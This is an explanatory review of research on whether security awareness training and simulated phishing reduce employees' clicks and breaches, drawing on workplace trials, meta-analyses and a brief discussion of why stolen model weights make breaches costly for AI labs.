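# Does security awareness training reduce breaches? The evidence and what it means for AI labs

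## What security awareness training is and how its results are measured

Security awareness training teaches staff to recognise, avoid and report security threats. Its main target is phishing, in which a deceptive message tries to make the recipient open a link or file, give up a password or approve a login. In the annual survey by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 84% of large businesses reported training their staff in the previous twelve months, against 19% of businesses of all sizes. In *Beyond the Click* (2026), an article in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*, Dawkins and Haney of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) call the effectiveness of this training "a hotly-debated topic". People disagree about it partly because they measure different things.

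### A year of training

Security awareness training usually combines a yearly online course for all staff with simulated phishing, in which an organisation sends fake phishing messages to its own employees. Anyone who falls for a fake message gets a lesson on the spot, known as embedded training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, describes how UC San Diego Health, a large Californian healthcare provider, ran both the course and simulated phishing in 2023.

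Dana's training starts with a course that the HR system assigns automatically when she joins. She has a few weeks to watch the videos and answer the quiz questions, all written by a training vendor, KnowBe4. Much of the material covers social engineering, which means getting access by deceiving people instead of by breaking software. The system assigns the course again 365 days after she finishes. On average, 83.7% of UC San Diego Health's employees were up to date on the course when a fake email reached them.

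The fake emails come about once a month, without warning. In her second month Dana gets a notice about a shared document, takes it for junk and deletes it. She gets no training, because embedded training reaches only the people who click. At UC San Diego Health, that was about one recipient in ten in a typical campaign. Two months later an email tells her that staff must renew the building access rights on their badges every three months, and offers a link. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) tested this lure, the story used in a phishing message, on real employees. Dana clicks, and a page tells her that the email was a simulation and how to spot the next one.

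UC San Diego Health tried four versions of that page. Static pages gave people text to read, while interactive pages asked them questions about an example email. Each type came in a generic form and a "contextual" form, which used the email the person had clicked on. All four ended with a button to confirm completion, but Dana could close the page without pressing it, as many real employees did. Some employers are stricter. The organisation in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) emailed anyone who clicked a link, downloaded an attachment or submitted information, and that email led to compulsory training.

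By the time Dana takes the course again, she has received eight to twelve fake emails and one lesson, on which she spent as long as she chose.

### Why organisations run it

Organisations train their staff in security largely because they have to. In its *July 2017 OCR Cyber Newsletter* (2017), the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reminded health organisations that federal rules require them to train their whole workforce, including managers. The department also recommends monthly simulated phishing for medium and large providers. New York's financial regulator tightened its rule in 2023, and firms must now train all personnel at least once a year and cover social engineering, according to *MFC NYDFS Report 2023* (2023), a summary by the consultancy MorganFranklin. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, note that the payment-card industry's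 security standard and the international standard ISO 27001 also require training. Ho and colleagues cite insurance guidelines as well as regulation as a reason for training, and DSIT found that 47% of UK businesses have some insurance against cyber attacks.

These duties also limit how many people a study can leave untrained for comparison. Rozema and Davis ran their trial at a US financial technology company that had to train most of its staff every year to stay compliant. They could therefore leave only 529 of 14,051 people untrained, and those 529 got the training afterwards.

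Many security teams also believe in awareness training. UC San Diego tells its employees to "Be a Human Firewall". The HHS newsletter claims that an informed workforce could have prevented ransomware events such as WannaCry, but WannaCry spread by itself between unpatched Windows computers. Practitioners make a better case in CISO Series' *Should You Phish Your Employees or Not?*, a newsletter for security managers. Matt Seitz, of the Santa Clara County Office of Education, compares a phishing simulation to a fire drill, which lets people practise without tricking them. Emre Saglam, of Anyscale, assumes that someone will click eventually and wants staff to know what to do next. If they are right, training should lead people to report phishing more often and faster, and a study that counts only clicks would miss this benefit.

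In its guidance *Phishing attacks*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) agrees that staff who feel safe reporting can be "a valuable early warning system", but it thinks organisations rely too heavily on phishing simulations. It suspects simulations are popular partly because they produce clear numbers.

### From message to breach

A phishing attack takes several steps and can fail at any of them. The mail system has to deliver the message, and the recipient has to open it, click, and give up a password or login code. The attacker then has to use the account, reach a system that holds something valuable, and take the data. In another common version, the click starts a malicious program on the recipient's computer, and the recipient doesn't give up a password.

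NCSC's *Multi-layered phishing mitigations* (2024) describes a real case in which the outcome of an attack depended on much more than whether staff clicked. Attackers sent 1,800 emails carrying malware, disguised as an urgent invoice, to a financial company with about 4,000 staff. The mail filter stopped 1,750, and staff clicked on 14 of the 50 that got through. Thirteen of those clicks caused no infection because the company had kept its computers up to date. The other infected one machine, but the company detected and blocked the malware's attempt to contact its operator, then cleaned the machine within a few hours. Staff reported 25 of the 50 emails, some of them after clicking, and those reports gave the company its first sign that anything had got past the filter. The click rate, the share of recipients who open the link, was 28%, but the attackers got no further than one computer. If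 the computers had been out of date, the same click rate could have led to 14 infections.

Studies of training mostly watch the middle of this chain.

| Link | Do training studies measure it? |
|---|---|
| Message delivered | Simulations skip it: the organisation lets its own fakes past the filter |
| Message opened | Sometimes |
| Link clicked | Nearly always |
| Password or code given up | Sometimes, if the fake site asks for one |
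| Account used | Rarely |
| System reached | Rarely |
| Data taken | Rarely |

Employees can report an email at any point after delivery, so reporting is separate from the sequence of opening, clicking and entering login details. The reporting rate is the share of recipients who tell the security team. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) gives an idea of typical rates from 192,840 simulated emails across 17 campaigns. Staff clicked on 12.47% of the emails and reported 5.62%. In the campaigns that tracked opens and login entries, they opened 35.15% and entered a password or other login details in response to 2.99%. The same person can click and then report, so the people who clicked and the people who reported overlap.

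These counts contain errors. Organisations detect opened emails with a tiny tracking image, and Rozema and Davis point out that mail settings can distort the result. Security software sometimes follows links automatically, which can be mistaken for an employee's click, and Ho and colleagues had to exclude clicks that came from Microsoft's own network. An employee who phones the help desk instead of pressing the "Report Phish" button is not counted as having reported the email.

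Quiz scores are an even less direct measure of breaches, because they record what people know when they are paying attention to the subject. NIST's guide for US federal agencies, *Building a Cybersecurity and Privacy Learning Program* (Merritt, Hansche and colleagues, 2024), suggests testing staff before a course, immediately after it and three months later. It also suggests tracking phishing-test responses and the security incidents that employees cause. The guide cites NIST research in which participants said their organisations often relied on a few measures that gave an incomplete picture.

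It is hard to measure the effect of training by counting breaches, partly because organisations miss some breaches and don't disclose others, as DSIT acknowledges in its own survey. DSIT also counts phishing attacks together with successful break-ins, so 43% of UK businesses can report a breach or attack in a year while the median cost of the worst one is £0.

The other obstacle is sample size. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed 2,095 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a five-point difference in click rates. If one employee in a thousand let in a real attacker each year and training halved that rate, the same calculation gives roughly 63,000 people per group, more than almost any employer could supply.

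For an AI lab, a breach can cause a loss that nobody can undo. A lab's model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model on their own computers, out of the lab's sight, and can retrain it to drop its safeguards. The lab cannot recall copied weights the way it can reset a stolen password. Labs also have to protect their unreleased models and their training methods, which may fit in one document and could save a competitor a great deal of money. State intelligence services, rival companies, criminals or someone on the staff might want any of these. Such attackers do not need many employees to click. If an attacker writes to 20 employees and each has a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 88%. If each person's chance falls to 9%, the chance of at least one click is still 85%.

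### Reading the statistics

Click rates depend heavily on the lure. At UC San Diego Health, 1.8% of recipients clicked on a fake Outlook password notice and 30.8% on a fake change to the vacation policy. An organisation that sent the vacation email in January and the password notice in June could report a 94% fall in clicks even if nobody had learned anything. Researchers guard against this by using a control group of comparable people who get the same messages at the same time but no training. Members of Ho and colleagues' control group who clicked saw a "404" error, the ordinary notice for a missing web page.

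Comparable groups of trained and untrained people are hard to find. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, people who clicked on one fake email, and so saw the teaching page, clicked on the next one 20.04% of the time, compared with 9.25% for people who had not clicked and so got no lesson. Clickers were probably more prone to click in the first place, so these figures don't show that the lesson doubled the risk. Random assignment solves this problem by spreading careful and careless people about equally across the groups. UC San Diego Health randomly assigned its staff to five groups of roughly 3,950. It could not do the same for the yearly course, which everyone had to take, so Ho and colleagues used a weaker test, comparing people who had finished it recently with people who had finished it long ago.

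Researchers can state the gap between a trained group and a control group in percentage points or as a relative change. The first is the difference between the two groups' rates, and the second is that difference as a share of the control group's rate. In Ho and colleagues' data, 3.44% of the control group clicked on a fake login warning, against 1.14% of the group with generic static pages, a fall of 2.3 points, or 67%. On a fake traffic ticket, the control group's rate was 20.39% and the contextual static group's was 16.37%, a fall of 4.0 points, or 20%. The traffic-ticket result is the smaller relative change but the larger drop in clicks, with 40 fewer per thousand emails compared with 23 fewer for the login warning.

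Many trials report an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 10% click rate is odds of 10 to 90, or 0.11. The odds ratio is the trained group's odds divided by the control group's, and a value of 1 means no difference. It is close to the ratio of the two groups' click rates only when clicks are rare. If 2% of the control group clicks, an odds ratio of 0.5 means that about 1% of the trained group does, but if 50% of the control group clicks, it means that 33% of the trained group does.

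Ho and colleagues' main result for embedded training was an odds ratio of 0.905, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.863 to 0.950. The interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. Because it excludes 1, the researchers call the result statistically significant, which means that chance alone would rarely produce it. A significant effect can still be small, and a study of nearly 20,000 people can detect it. The control group's click rate, averaged over the ten lures, was 13.8%. Applying the odds ratio to that figure gives 12.6%, a drop of 1.1 points. The raw gap between the groups was 1.7 points. The two drops can differ because the statistical model also adjusts for the lure, the month and each person's earlier failures, and leaves out the first month, before anyone had seen a lesson. The paper describes this result as "9.5% less likely", as "1.7%" and, in its introduction,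 as "only 2%", so it can be quoted to make training look more or less effective.

Classroom studies tend to use a standardised effect size, *d*, which lets researchers compare tests with different scoring. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If trained people average 75 on a quiz, untrained people average 70 and the standard deviation is 10, then *d* is 0.5, and the average trained person scores higher than about 69% of the untrained. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A common way to convert an odds ratio to *d* is to multiply its natural logarithm by 0.55, which gives a *d* of about 0.055 for Ho and colleagues' result.

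## Classroom tests, laboratory experiments and pooled results

Volunteers who learn about phishing in a classroom or laboratory improve far more than the staff of UC San Diego Health did. The average effect size (*d*) across published studies of security awareness training is 0.75, compared with about 0.055 for the UC San Diego staff. Most of those studies tested what people knew, often soon after the training.

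### The first embedded-training experiments

In the mid-2000s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave volunteers anti-phishing advice that organisations had already put online. Volunteers who read it got better at recognising fake websites, but they also rejected more real ones. Hardly anyone read such materials unprompted. The university's CyLab Usable Privacy and Security Laboratory noted in its slides that people could learn from them "if only we could get them to read them".

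To get round this, Ponnurangam Kumaraguru, a graduate student there, and his colleagues built PhishGuru, an embedded-training system that taught its lesson in a short cartoon. *Protecting People from Phishing* (2007) compared two versions of the lesson with the security notices that companies usually emailed out. The embedded training worked better in the laboratory.

They then tested whether the lesson lasted. Three groups of 14 volunteers role-played working through an inbox of phishing, spam and real messages, the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's reported in 2007. People who had fallen for a phishing message and read the cartoon still remembered the lesson a week later, according to Lorrie Cranor, Kumaraguru's supervisor, in Scientific American.

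The next two experiments took place outside the laboratory. In *Lessons From a Real World Evaluation of Anti-Phishing Training*, Kumaraguru and Sheng (2008) tested PhishGuru on employees of a Portuguese company and extended it to spear phishing, which attackers write for a particular person or small group. They concluded that the laboratory findings held up. In *School of Phish* (2009), the team followed 515 people and found that those who had seen the cartoon retained what they had learned after 28 days. In his doctoral thesis, *PhishGuru*, Kumaraguru (2009) added that trained people were just as willing as before to click on links in legitimate messages. This matters because people who distrust every email will also avoid phishing, but will be hard to work with.

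These results were a good reason for optimism, because the team had compared embedded training with the usual alternative, tried it on real employees and found that its effect lasted for weeks. Companies took up the method on a large scale. Zhang (2018), in *Knowledge Expiration in Security Awareness Training*, cites an Ernst & Young survey in which 79% of organisations were sending simulated phishing to their staff, and suggests that Kumaraguru's findings may explain why.

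But the evidence behind that expansion was thin. *Spear phishing* (2014), an article in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, criticized Kumaraguru's comparison with security notices because the participants were students who imagined what they would do with a message. That objection doesn't apply to the Portuguese company or to *School of Phish*, but those were only two sites, and the longest follow-up was four weeks, while courses are usually a year apart.

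### Pooling 69 studies

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. The largest on security training, *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024), combined 69 studies covering phishing, passwords and other topics.

| What the studies measured | *d* | 95% interval | Share of untrained people whom the average trained person beats |
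|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes together | 0.75 | 0.58 to 0.92 | 77% |
| Knowledge, attitudes and similar | 1.02 | 0.58 to 1.46 | 85% |
| Behaviour | 0.36 | −0.09 to 0.80 | 64% |

By the usual convention, the effect on knowledge and attitudes is large. The overall figure of 0.75 is close to large, but it combines quiz scores with clicks, so it is a poor guide to either. *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, a post by one of the researchers on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, explains that more of the studies measured knowledge, attitudes or intentions (48) than behaviour (33). Quoting 0.75 as the effect of training on phishing is therefore misleading, because the figure mostly reflects test results.

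The behaviour figure is the one relevant to breaches, and it is very uncertain. Its interval runs from slightly below zero to 0.80, so the data are consistent with a large benefit, no benefit or a slight harm. If we start from the 13.8% click rate in Ho and colleagues' control group and convert *d* to an odds ratio, a *d* of 0.36 would cut the click rate to about 7.7%. The rate would be 3.6% at the top of the interval and 15.9% at the bottom.

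Prümmer and colleagues conclude that there is "a clear inability of current training approaches to change behaviour". Their numbers don't support so strong a claim. The pooled result doesn't rule out zero effect, but their best estimate is that training nearly halves the click rate. A fairer conclusion is that the pooled studies can't settle whether training changes behaviour.

Training probably affects knowledge more than behaviour, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The two estimates differ by 0.66, and each has a wide interval. If they were independent, the interval for the difference would run from about 0.03 to 1.29, which only just excludes zero. They aren't quite independent, because at least 12 of the 69 studies measured both.

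The behaviour estimate may also overstate the effect of training. In some of the 33 studies, people reported their own behaviour, and people who have just taken a course know the right answer. However, the 0.36 comes from studies that compared separate groups of trained and untrained people. That is a stronger design than testing the same people before and after training, because people can improve on a second test through practice alone.

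The researchers don't know why behaviour lags. Psychologists expect some gap because intentions are easier to change than actions, but the Leiden team thinks this gap is too big to explain that way. It suspects that courses teach every security habit in the same way, although choosing a password and judging an email are different skills. The measures may also add to the gap. A quiz tests exactly what the course just taught, while a click also depends on the lure, the time of day and how busy the person is. This extra variation makes any effect look smaller in standard deviations.

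Other pooled analyses have also found a benefit, though results varied widely. *How effective are social engineering interventions?* (Bullee and Junger, 2020) combined 19 studies of efforts to protect people from social engineering. Some efforts worked very well and others did nothing. Intensive training did better than light training, and training on one narrow threat did better than broad training. The Leiden team, by contrast, found no significant difference between games, presentations and discussions, or between online and in-person teaching. The amount of training and its focus may matter more than its format. *Effectiveness of social engineering interventions over time*, a student thesis covering studies from 2015 to 2021, found a pooled effect of 0.50, between the Leiden figures for behaviour and for all outcomes.

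An average improvement doesn't show how many people still fall for phishing. *A Systematic Review of Residual Risk in Cybersecurity Awareness Training* covers 26 studies from 2008 to 2025 and examines the mistakes people kept making after training. The share who still fell for phishing was often above 10%, and gaps in knowledge often exceeded 30%.

### How quickly the gains fade

The best study of how the effects of training fade is *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time* (Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues, 2020). It took place at a German state surveying office with about 2,200 employees, which gave all its staff a tutorial of three to four hours, partly about phishing. The researchers then asked volunteers to sort 20 screenshots of emails, half of them phishing, into real and fake. They tested a different group at each interval, so nobody could improve by having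 seen the screenshots before.

Staff spotted 62% of the phishing emails before the tutorial and 80% straight afterwards. The researchers' main measure was *d′* ("d-prime"), which shows how well people separate phishing from legitimate mail and is unrelated to the effect size *d*. A *d′* of zero means they did no better than guessing, and someone who calls every email phishing gets no credit for catching all the phishing emails.

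| Time since the tutorial | People tested | *d′* |
|---|---|---|
| Before it | 72 | 1.11 |
| Straight after | 35 | 2.13 |
| 4 months | 34 | 1.60 |
| 6 months | 37 | 1.45 |
| 8 months | 54 | 1.39 |
| 12 months, no reminder | 36 | 1.55 |

In the table, the improvement fades gradually, with about half left at four months and a third at six. It was still statistically significant at four months but not at six or eight, so Reinheimer and colleagues say that the effect had worn off by six months, and others have repeated this. But the six-month group had only 37 people, and its data fit both a complete loss and staff having kept three-quarters of what they learned. The score was higher at 12 months than at six, which is probably noise and gives an idea of how noisy the other rows are.

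Six months after the tutorial, the researchers also tried four reminders on other groups: a text, a video, a set of interactive examples and a shorter text. The first three took under ten minutes. Straight after the reminder, these three groups scored between 1.61 and 1.80, against 1.45 for people who had not had one. That reversed at most about half of the decline in scores since the tutorial. The shorter text, which took about three minutes, did not raise scores significantly above the level before the tutorial.

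Reinheimer and colleagues report that the video and the interactive examples still helped six months later, and the office decided to send both to all staff twice a year. The evidence for this lasting effect is weaker than the evidence for fading. The researchers could match only 17 people who had seen the video and 12 who had seen the interactive examples to their earlier answers. These groups scored 1.77 and 1.96, significantly above the level before the tutorial. But the more useful comparison is with people who had no reminder, who scored 1.55 at the same point. With groups this small, a gap of 0.2 to 0.4 could easily be chance.

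Other researchers have found both faster and slower forgetting. Sikolia, Biros and Zhang (2023), in *How Effective Are SETA Programs Anyway*, found that a training session raised employees' security knowledge by 12 to 17%, but the increase was gone within a month. Technical knowledge faded faster than practical knowledge, as Zhang had found in his 2018 pilot work. Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues (2022), in *Phishing awareness and education*, gave German students an online version of the surveying office's phishing course. The students spotted 63% of phishing emails before the course, 90% straight after and 85% five months later.

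The students' course probably explains part of the difference. It took an average of 108 minutes in trials and covered only phishing, and students had to pass an exercise at the end of each chapter before starting the next. However, the researchers could analyse results for only 16 of the 46 students who started, and the students saw the same screenshots in all three tests. The students also lost all their improvement in spotting fake addresses that differed from the real one by a letter or two, as in "arnazon". They spotted 46% of these before the course, 71% after it and 42% five months later.

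Xin Luo, a management professor, writes in the abstract of *Phish me once, shame on you; phish me twice, shame on me* that earlier research found employees typically forget anti-phishing training after one to six months. If that is right, staff trained once a year spend at least half the year remembering little of what they learned. More frequent training is the obvious remedy, but in *Psychological manipulation*, published by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, a researcher who ran social-engineering experiments warns that repeating the same message over and over is also ineffective.

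### Why volunteers do better than busy staff

A person taking a phishing test knows that some of the emails are fake. In the surveying office's test half of them were, whereas in a real inbox phishing is a small fraction of the mail and the recipient is trying to get something else done. The test also made dangerous links easier to spot, because each screenshot containing one showed the mouse pointer over the link and the true address displayed. At their desks, employees would have had to think of checking the address themselves.

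Reinheimer and colleagues acknowledge that this is a "best case". They argue that someone who can't recognise phishing when looking for it won't recognise it when distracted, which is a fair argument for testing knowledge. But a good score doesn't guarantee that someone will spot phishing at work. The test was harder than real life in one respect, because the researchers discarded the answers of 26 people who had looked things up, while security teams want people to check with someone else.

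Volunteers also spend more time learning. Berens and colleagues paid students up to €40 and made them pass each chapter, while most staff at UC San Diego Health spent very little time on the lessons they saw after clicking a simulated phishing link. People who agree to take a test may also care more about the subject than those who ignore the invitation. The surveying office made its tutorial compulsory, but only about a fifth of its staff took part in the evaluation.

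The last problem affects the published research as a whole. In *A systematic review of current cybersecurity training methods* (2023), the Leiden researchers Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg surveyed the same literature before their meta-analysis. Of the 89 studies that tested a training programme, 62 reported positive effects, five reported no effect or a negative one, and the rest were mixed or descriptive. Only 13 assigned people to groups at random, and half had 96 participants or fewer. Even the 27 that measured "objective behaviour" mostly did so by asking people to pick out phishing emails or fake websites, which is more like taking a quiz than doing ordinary work.

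Small studies and selective publication can together make a modest effect look strong. Suppose the true effect of training on behaviour is 0.36, the Leiden estimate, and many teams each test it on 96 people, half of them trained. Only about four in ten teams would get a statistically significant result. With so few people, a result is significant only if the observed effect is about 0.4 or more, so every significant result would overstate the true effect. If the other six in ten teams don't publish, the published average will be too high.

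These counts don't show how many failed studies went unpublished. The Leiden researchers searched for dissertations as well as journal articles, which helps, because students have to write up their failures. But the small samples and mostly positive results are a reason to expect larger, randomised studies to find smaller effects. Testing people at work doesn't solve the problem by itself. *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing* (2019) found that many field experiments also had weak controls and poor sampling, which may explain why their results contradict one another.

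## Randomized trials in workplaces

Since 2014, a few large employers have let researchers randomly assign staff to training and then test them with fake phishing emails during ordinary work. In most of these trials, training changed the click rate by less than two percentage points, and at one company the trained staff clicked more than the untrained. The exception is a Dutch ministry, where one fake email and a short note about it cut the share of staff who gave away a password by more than a third.

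### Lessons for people who click

UC San Diego Health ran the largest trial, with 19,789 employees, between January and October 2023. It assigned staff to a control group or to one of four teaching pages, and randomly split each group into four tracks that received the simulated phishing emails in different orders. In the first month, 9.7% of staff clicked. After eight emails, 56% had clicked at least once and 25.9% at least twice.

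Ho and colleagues point out that the trained groups' advantage of 1.7 points was small compared with the effect of the lure. The gap in click rates between the least and most tempting emails was 17 times as large. None of the four teaching pages did clearly better than the others.

| Page shown after a click | Closed at once | Median time on page | Completed | Click rate, averaged over the ten lures |
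|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | – | – | – | 13.8% |
| Generic static | 39.7% | 7 seconds | 32.6% | 12.2% |
| Generic interactive | 51.3% | 0 seconds | 15.6% | 11.9% |
| Contextual static | 37.3% | 10 seconds | 24.2% | 12.0% |
| Contextual interactive | 44.3% | 6 seconds | 23.5% | 12.1% |

These click rates cover everyone in each group, including people who never clicked and so never saw a page. The lesson may have helped those who saw it by more than 1.7 points. But an employer who buys embedded training gets the smaller average effect, because many of its staff will miss the lesson too.

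*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a study by three researchers at ETH Zurich, found an effect of similar size in the opposite direction. They worked with a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. The company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees between July 2019 and October 2020. A random half of them saw a teaching page whenever they entered login details on a fake site or enabled a macro (a small program inside a document) in an attachment. The page explained the mistake, pointed out the clues in the email and offered a video and quizzes, but reading it was optional. The other half saw no lesson. The company also varied the warnings on emails and the feedback on employees' reports of suspicious emails, which made twelve groups in all.

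Each half received about 59,000 emails. The trained half clicked 3,593 times (6.1%) and the untrained half 3,087 times (5.2%). The trained half also entered login details or enabled macros more often, 2,730 times compared with 2,155.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. The two halves had similar numbers of people who fell for no emails, or for only one, but 801 people in the trained half clicked on two or more, against 647 in the other. One would expect this pattern if the page caused the difference, because a lesson can't affect people who haven't seen it yet.

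Lain and colleagues suspect that the page gave people a false sense of safety. After the trial they sent a questionnaire to 1,000 randomly chosen participants, and 151 completed it. Among those who remembered the page, 43% chose the answer that it had made them feel safe, and 40% chose the answer that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the company had just stopped a real attack. In an interview for the group's next trial, *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, one employee described mistaking the page for "a specific feature that was developed by IT to protect us".

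Some people do have this misunderstanding, but the evidence that it caused the extra clicks is weak. Few people answered the questionnaire, and the answers were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether the people who felt safe were the ones who clicked again.

It isn't clear why embedded training helped slightly at one organisation and hurt slightly at the other. UC San Diego Health sent a fake phishing email every month, while the ETH group's partner company sent one about every two months. UC San Diego Health taught people as soon as they clicked, while the company waited until they had done something worse. Two-thirds of the company's participants also saw warnings on the emails. Any of these differences could matter, but neither team can say which one did. Neither trial showed a large effect from this kind of embedded training.

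A smaller trial that Deanna Caputo and colleagues published in 2014 would probably have missed an effect of this size, because its whole sample was smaller than any one of the five groups at UC San Diego Health. They ran three rounds of simulated phishing on 1,359 employees and found no significant difference between people who saw a static lesson and a control group.

### What people do with the lesson

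At UC San Diego Health, more than half of all training sessions ended within ten seconds, and only 5.5% lasted longer than 90 seconds. Some sessions may have been recorded as zero seconds because software blocked scripts, but people completed only 24% of the lessons. They completed 23% of first lessons and 24% of later ones, so boredom with repeated lessons doesn't explain the low rate. In one early laboratory study, volunteers spent 15 minutes on their training.

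Ho and colleagues then compared the few people who had completed at least one lesson with those who had seen a lesson but never completed one. With the interactive pages, those who had completed a lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email (odds ratio 0.809, interval 0.730 to 0.896). For someone with a 20% chance of clicking, that would mean a chance of about 17%.

This comparison isn't random, because people chose whether to finish. Those who did may simply be more careful, and so less likely to click with or without a lesson. Ho and colleagues have a good argument against this explanation. If carefulness were the whole reason, people who finished a static page should also have clicked less than those who didn't, but they did not (odds ratio 1.059, with an interval that includes 1). Each additional static lesson a person completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking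 later.

The argument is weaker than it looks, though, because the two kinds of page recorded completion differently. Anyone could scroll to the bottom of a static page and press the button that confirmed completion, but an interactive page showed the button only after the person had answered every question. For the generic pages, people completed half as many interactive lessons as static ones. Those who did finish an interactive lesson were probably more diligent, and that alone could produce a 19% gap.

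Random assignment at UC San Diego Health also leaves open whether finishing an interactive lesson reduces clicks. The two interactive groups and the two static groups had almost the same average click rates, 12.0% and 12.1%. But so few people finished an interactive lesson that a real 19% reduction in their click rate would have lowered their groups' averages by less than half a percentage point. To answer the question, an employer would have to choose at random who must finish a lesson, and UC San Diego Health didn't require anyone to finish one.

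Even if the whole 19% is real, the gain is modest. A click rate of 13.8% would fall to about 11.5% if every employee got the full benefit.

### Teaching or reminding

If few people read the lesson, most of any benefit must come from something else. The ETH Zurich group designed the trial in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* to find out what. A Swiss company randomly assigned 4,554 employees to nine groups of roughly 500, then sent them three fake emails over about six weeks in 2021. Employees failed only if they entered login details on the fake site. Depending on their group, those who failed saw a teaching page at once, received a link to it the next morning or got no teaching.

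As a deterrent, the IT department also emailed people in some groups the morning after their first failure, copying in their manager, to warn that another failure would mean compulsory training. The email gave no advice on how to recognise phishing. Other groups could win a box of chocolates for reporting a phishing email, but this made no measurable difference to how often they fell for one.

| What happened after a failure | People who failed at least once | Failed exactly two tests | Failed all three |
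|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Teaching page at once | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Teaching page the next morning | 146 | 13.7% | 0.0% |
| Warning email, no teaching | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |

Each of the three responses reduced repeat failures compared with no response, and the warning worked as well as the immediate lesson. People who got the warning also clicked on later emails less often than people who saw the lesson, and the lesson alone did not significantly reduce clicks. The researchers concluded that embedded training helps by reminding people that phishing exists, and that its content adds little.

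Their interviews with 25 volunteers support this. Almost none of the people who had failed had gone through the teaching page. Some had no time, and others closed it as soon as they saw the email was a test. The few who read it said they already knew the advice. One employee who had visited the link in all three emails explained, "ah, mail? Ah, link? That's just my way of working".

This is the best available test comparing teaching with reminding, but it is small. The evidence that the immediate lesson helped is that only one person who received it failed all three tests, compared with ten in the control group. The company also sent nobody a plain reminder. Its warnings included a threat and went to the person's manager, so fear may explain some of their effect.

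A larger trial at the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs had already produced similar results. Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues (2019), in *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, divided 10,929 employees into four groups. They randomly assigned whole units, which averaged about 60 people, because colleagues who sit together might share what they had learned.

On 5 November 2015, two of the groups received a fake email that asked them to register for a password-recovery service. At the end of the day, everyone in both groups, whether or not they had clicked, got a short message explaining that the email was a fake meant to raise awareness, with no tips on spotting phishing. One of these groups and a third group, which had received no fake email, then got three weekly infographics on what phishing is, how to recognise it and what to do about it. The fourth group was the control. On 15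 December the researchers sent all four groups a fake notice that their mailbox was full.

| Group | Gave away a password |
|---|---|
| Control group | 22% |
| Infographics | 16% |
| Fake email and explanation | 14% |
| Both | 13% |

A third of the control group clicked on the link, and click rates in the other groups were seven to nine percentage points lower. Infographics teaching people what to look for reduced clicks, but receiving one fake email beforehand reduced them at least as much, and adding the infographics to the fake email made no significant difference.

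If anything, these figures understate the effect, because one division of the ministry posted an online notice that the first email was fake, so some of the control group got a reminder too. With that division left out, and after adjusting for differences between the groups, the fake email lowered the share who gave away a password by 11 percentage points instead of eight.

The Dutch result is several times larger than the one at UC San Diego Health. The most important difference may be that the Dutch explanation went to everyone who received the fake email, while embedded training reaches only those who click. An employer could do the same at almost no cost by telling all its staff after each simulation that the email was a test.

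But the effect may not be the same everywhere. The ministry's second fake email looked much like its first, and both led to a fake site that asked for a password. Baillon and colleagues also note that employees may have become careful because they realised their employer could see who gave away a password. They tested people only once, 40 days after the fake email and 12 days after the last infographic, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted or whether a tenth fake email would work as well as the first.

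If the emails work mainly as reminders, their benefit should shrink as they get further apart. The ETH group suggests this is one reason why Caputo's trial and its own earlier study, of a programme that sent emails every two months, showed no improvement. The trials loosely fit this idea. Emails at least two weeks apart reduced repeat failures, monthly emails lowered clicks slightly, and emails every two months didn't help. The Dutch trial fits less well, since its effect was large after 40 days. The employers also differed in many other ways, and no trial has randomly varied how often staff receive fake emails.

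Even the Dutch effect would barely hinder an attacker who needs only one victim. If the attacker wrote to 20 employees, the chance that at least one gave away a password would fall from 99% to 95%.

### Compulsory courses

Everyone at UC San Diego Health had to take the yearly course, so Ho and colleagues could only compare staff who had finished it recently with staff who had finished it long ago. If the course helped but its effect faded, recent finishers should have clicked less. Instead, each additional 30 days since the course was associated with 0.2% lower odds of clicking, a difference that was not statistically significant. Staff who had finished within the past month did no better than those who were overdue to take it again.

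This is good evidence that the course gave staff no temporary protection. It doesn't rule out a permanent benefit, because staff who took the course years ago would still have that benefit, and there was no untrained group to compare them with.

Rozema and Davis did include an untrained control group. Their trial at the financial technology company ran from December 2024 to April 2025, and 12,511 employees completed it. Of these, 6,023 watched a training vendor's videos and took a quiz, 6,026 did the same and then picked out the suspicious features of example emails in interactive exercises, and 462 received no training. Both courses were compulsory. Within three months of the training, each employee received one fake email.

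| Group | Clicked | Reported the email |
|---|---|---|
| No training yet | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Videos and quiz | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| Videos, quiz and exercises | 10.4% | 9.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The control group is too small to support Rozema and Davis's firm conclusion that current training is ineffective. By a rough calculation, the true effect of training could be anywhere from a click rate about two percentage points lower to one three and a half points higher. That range includes both no improvement and an improvement as large as the one at UC San Diego Health. It excludes a big effect, such as halving a 10% click rate.

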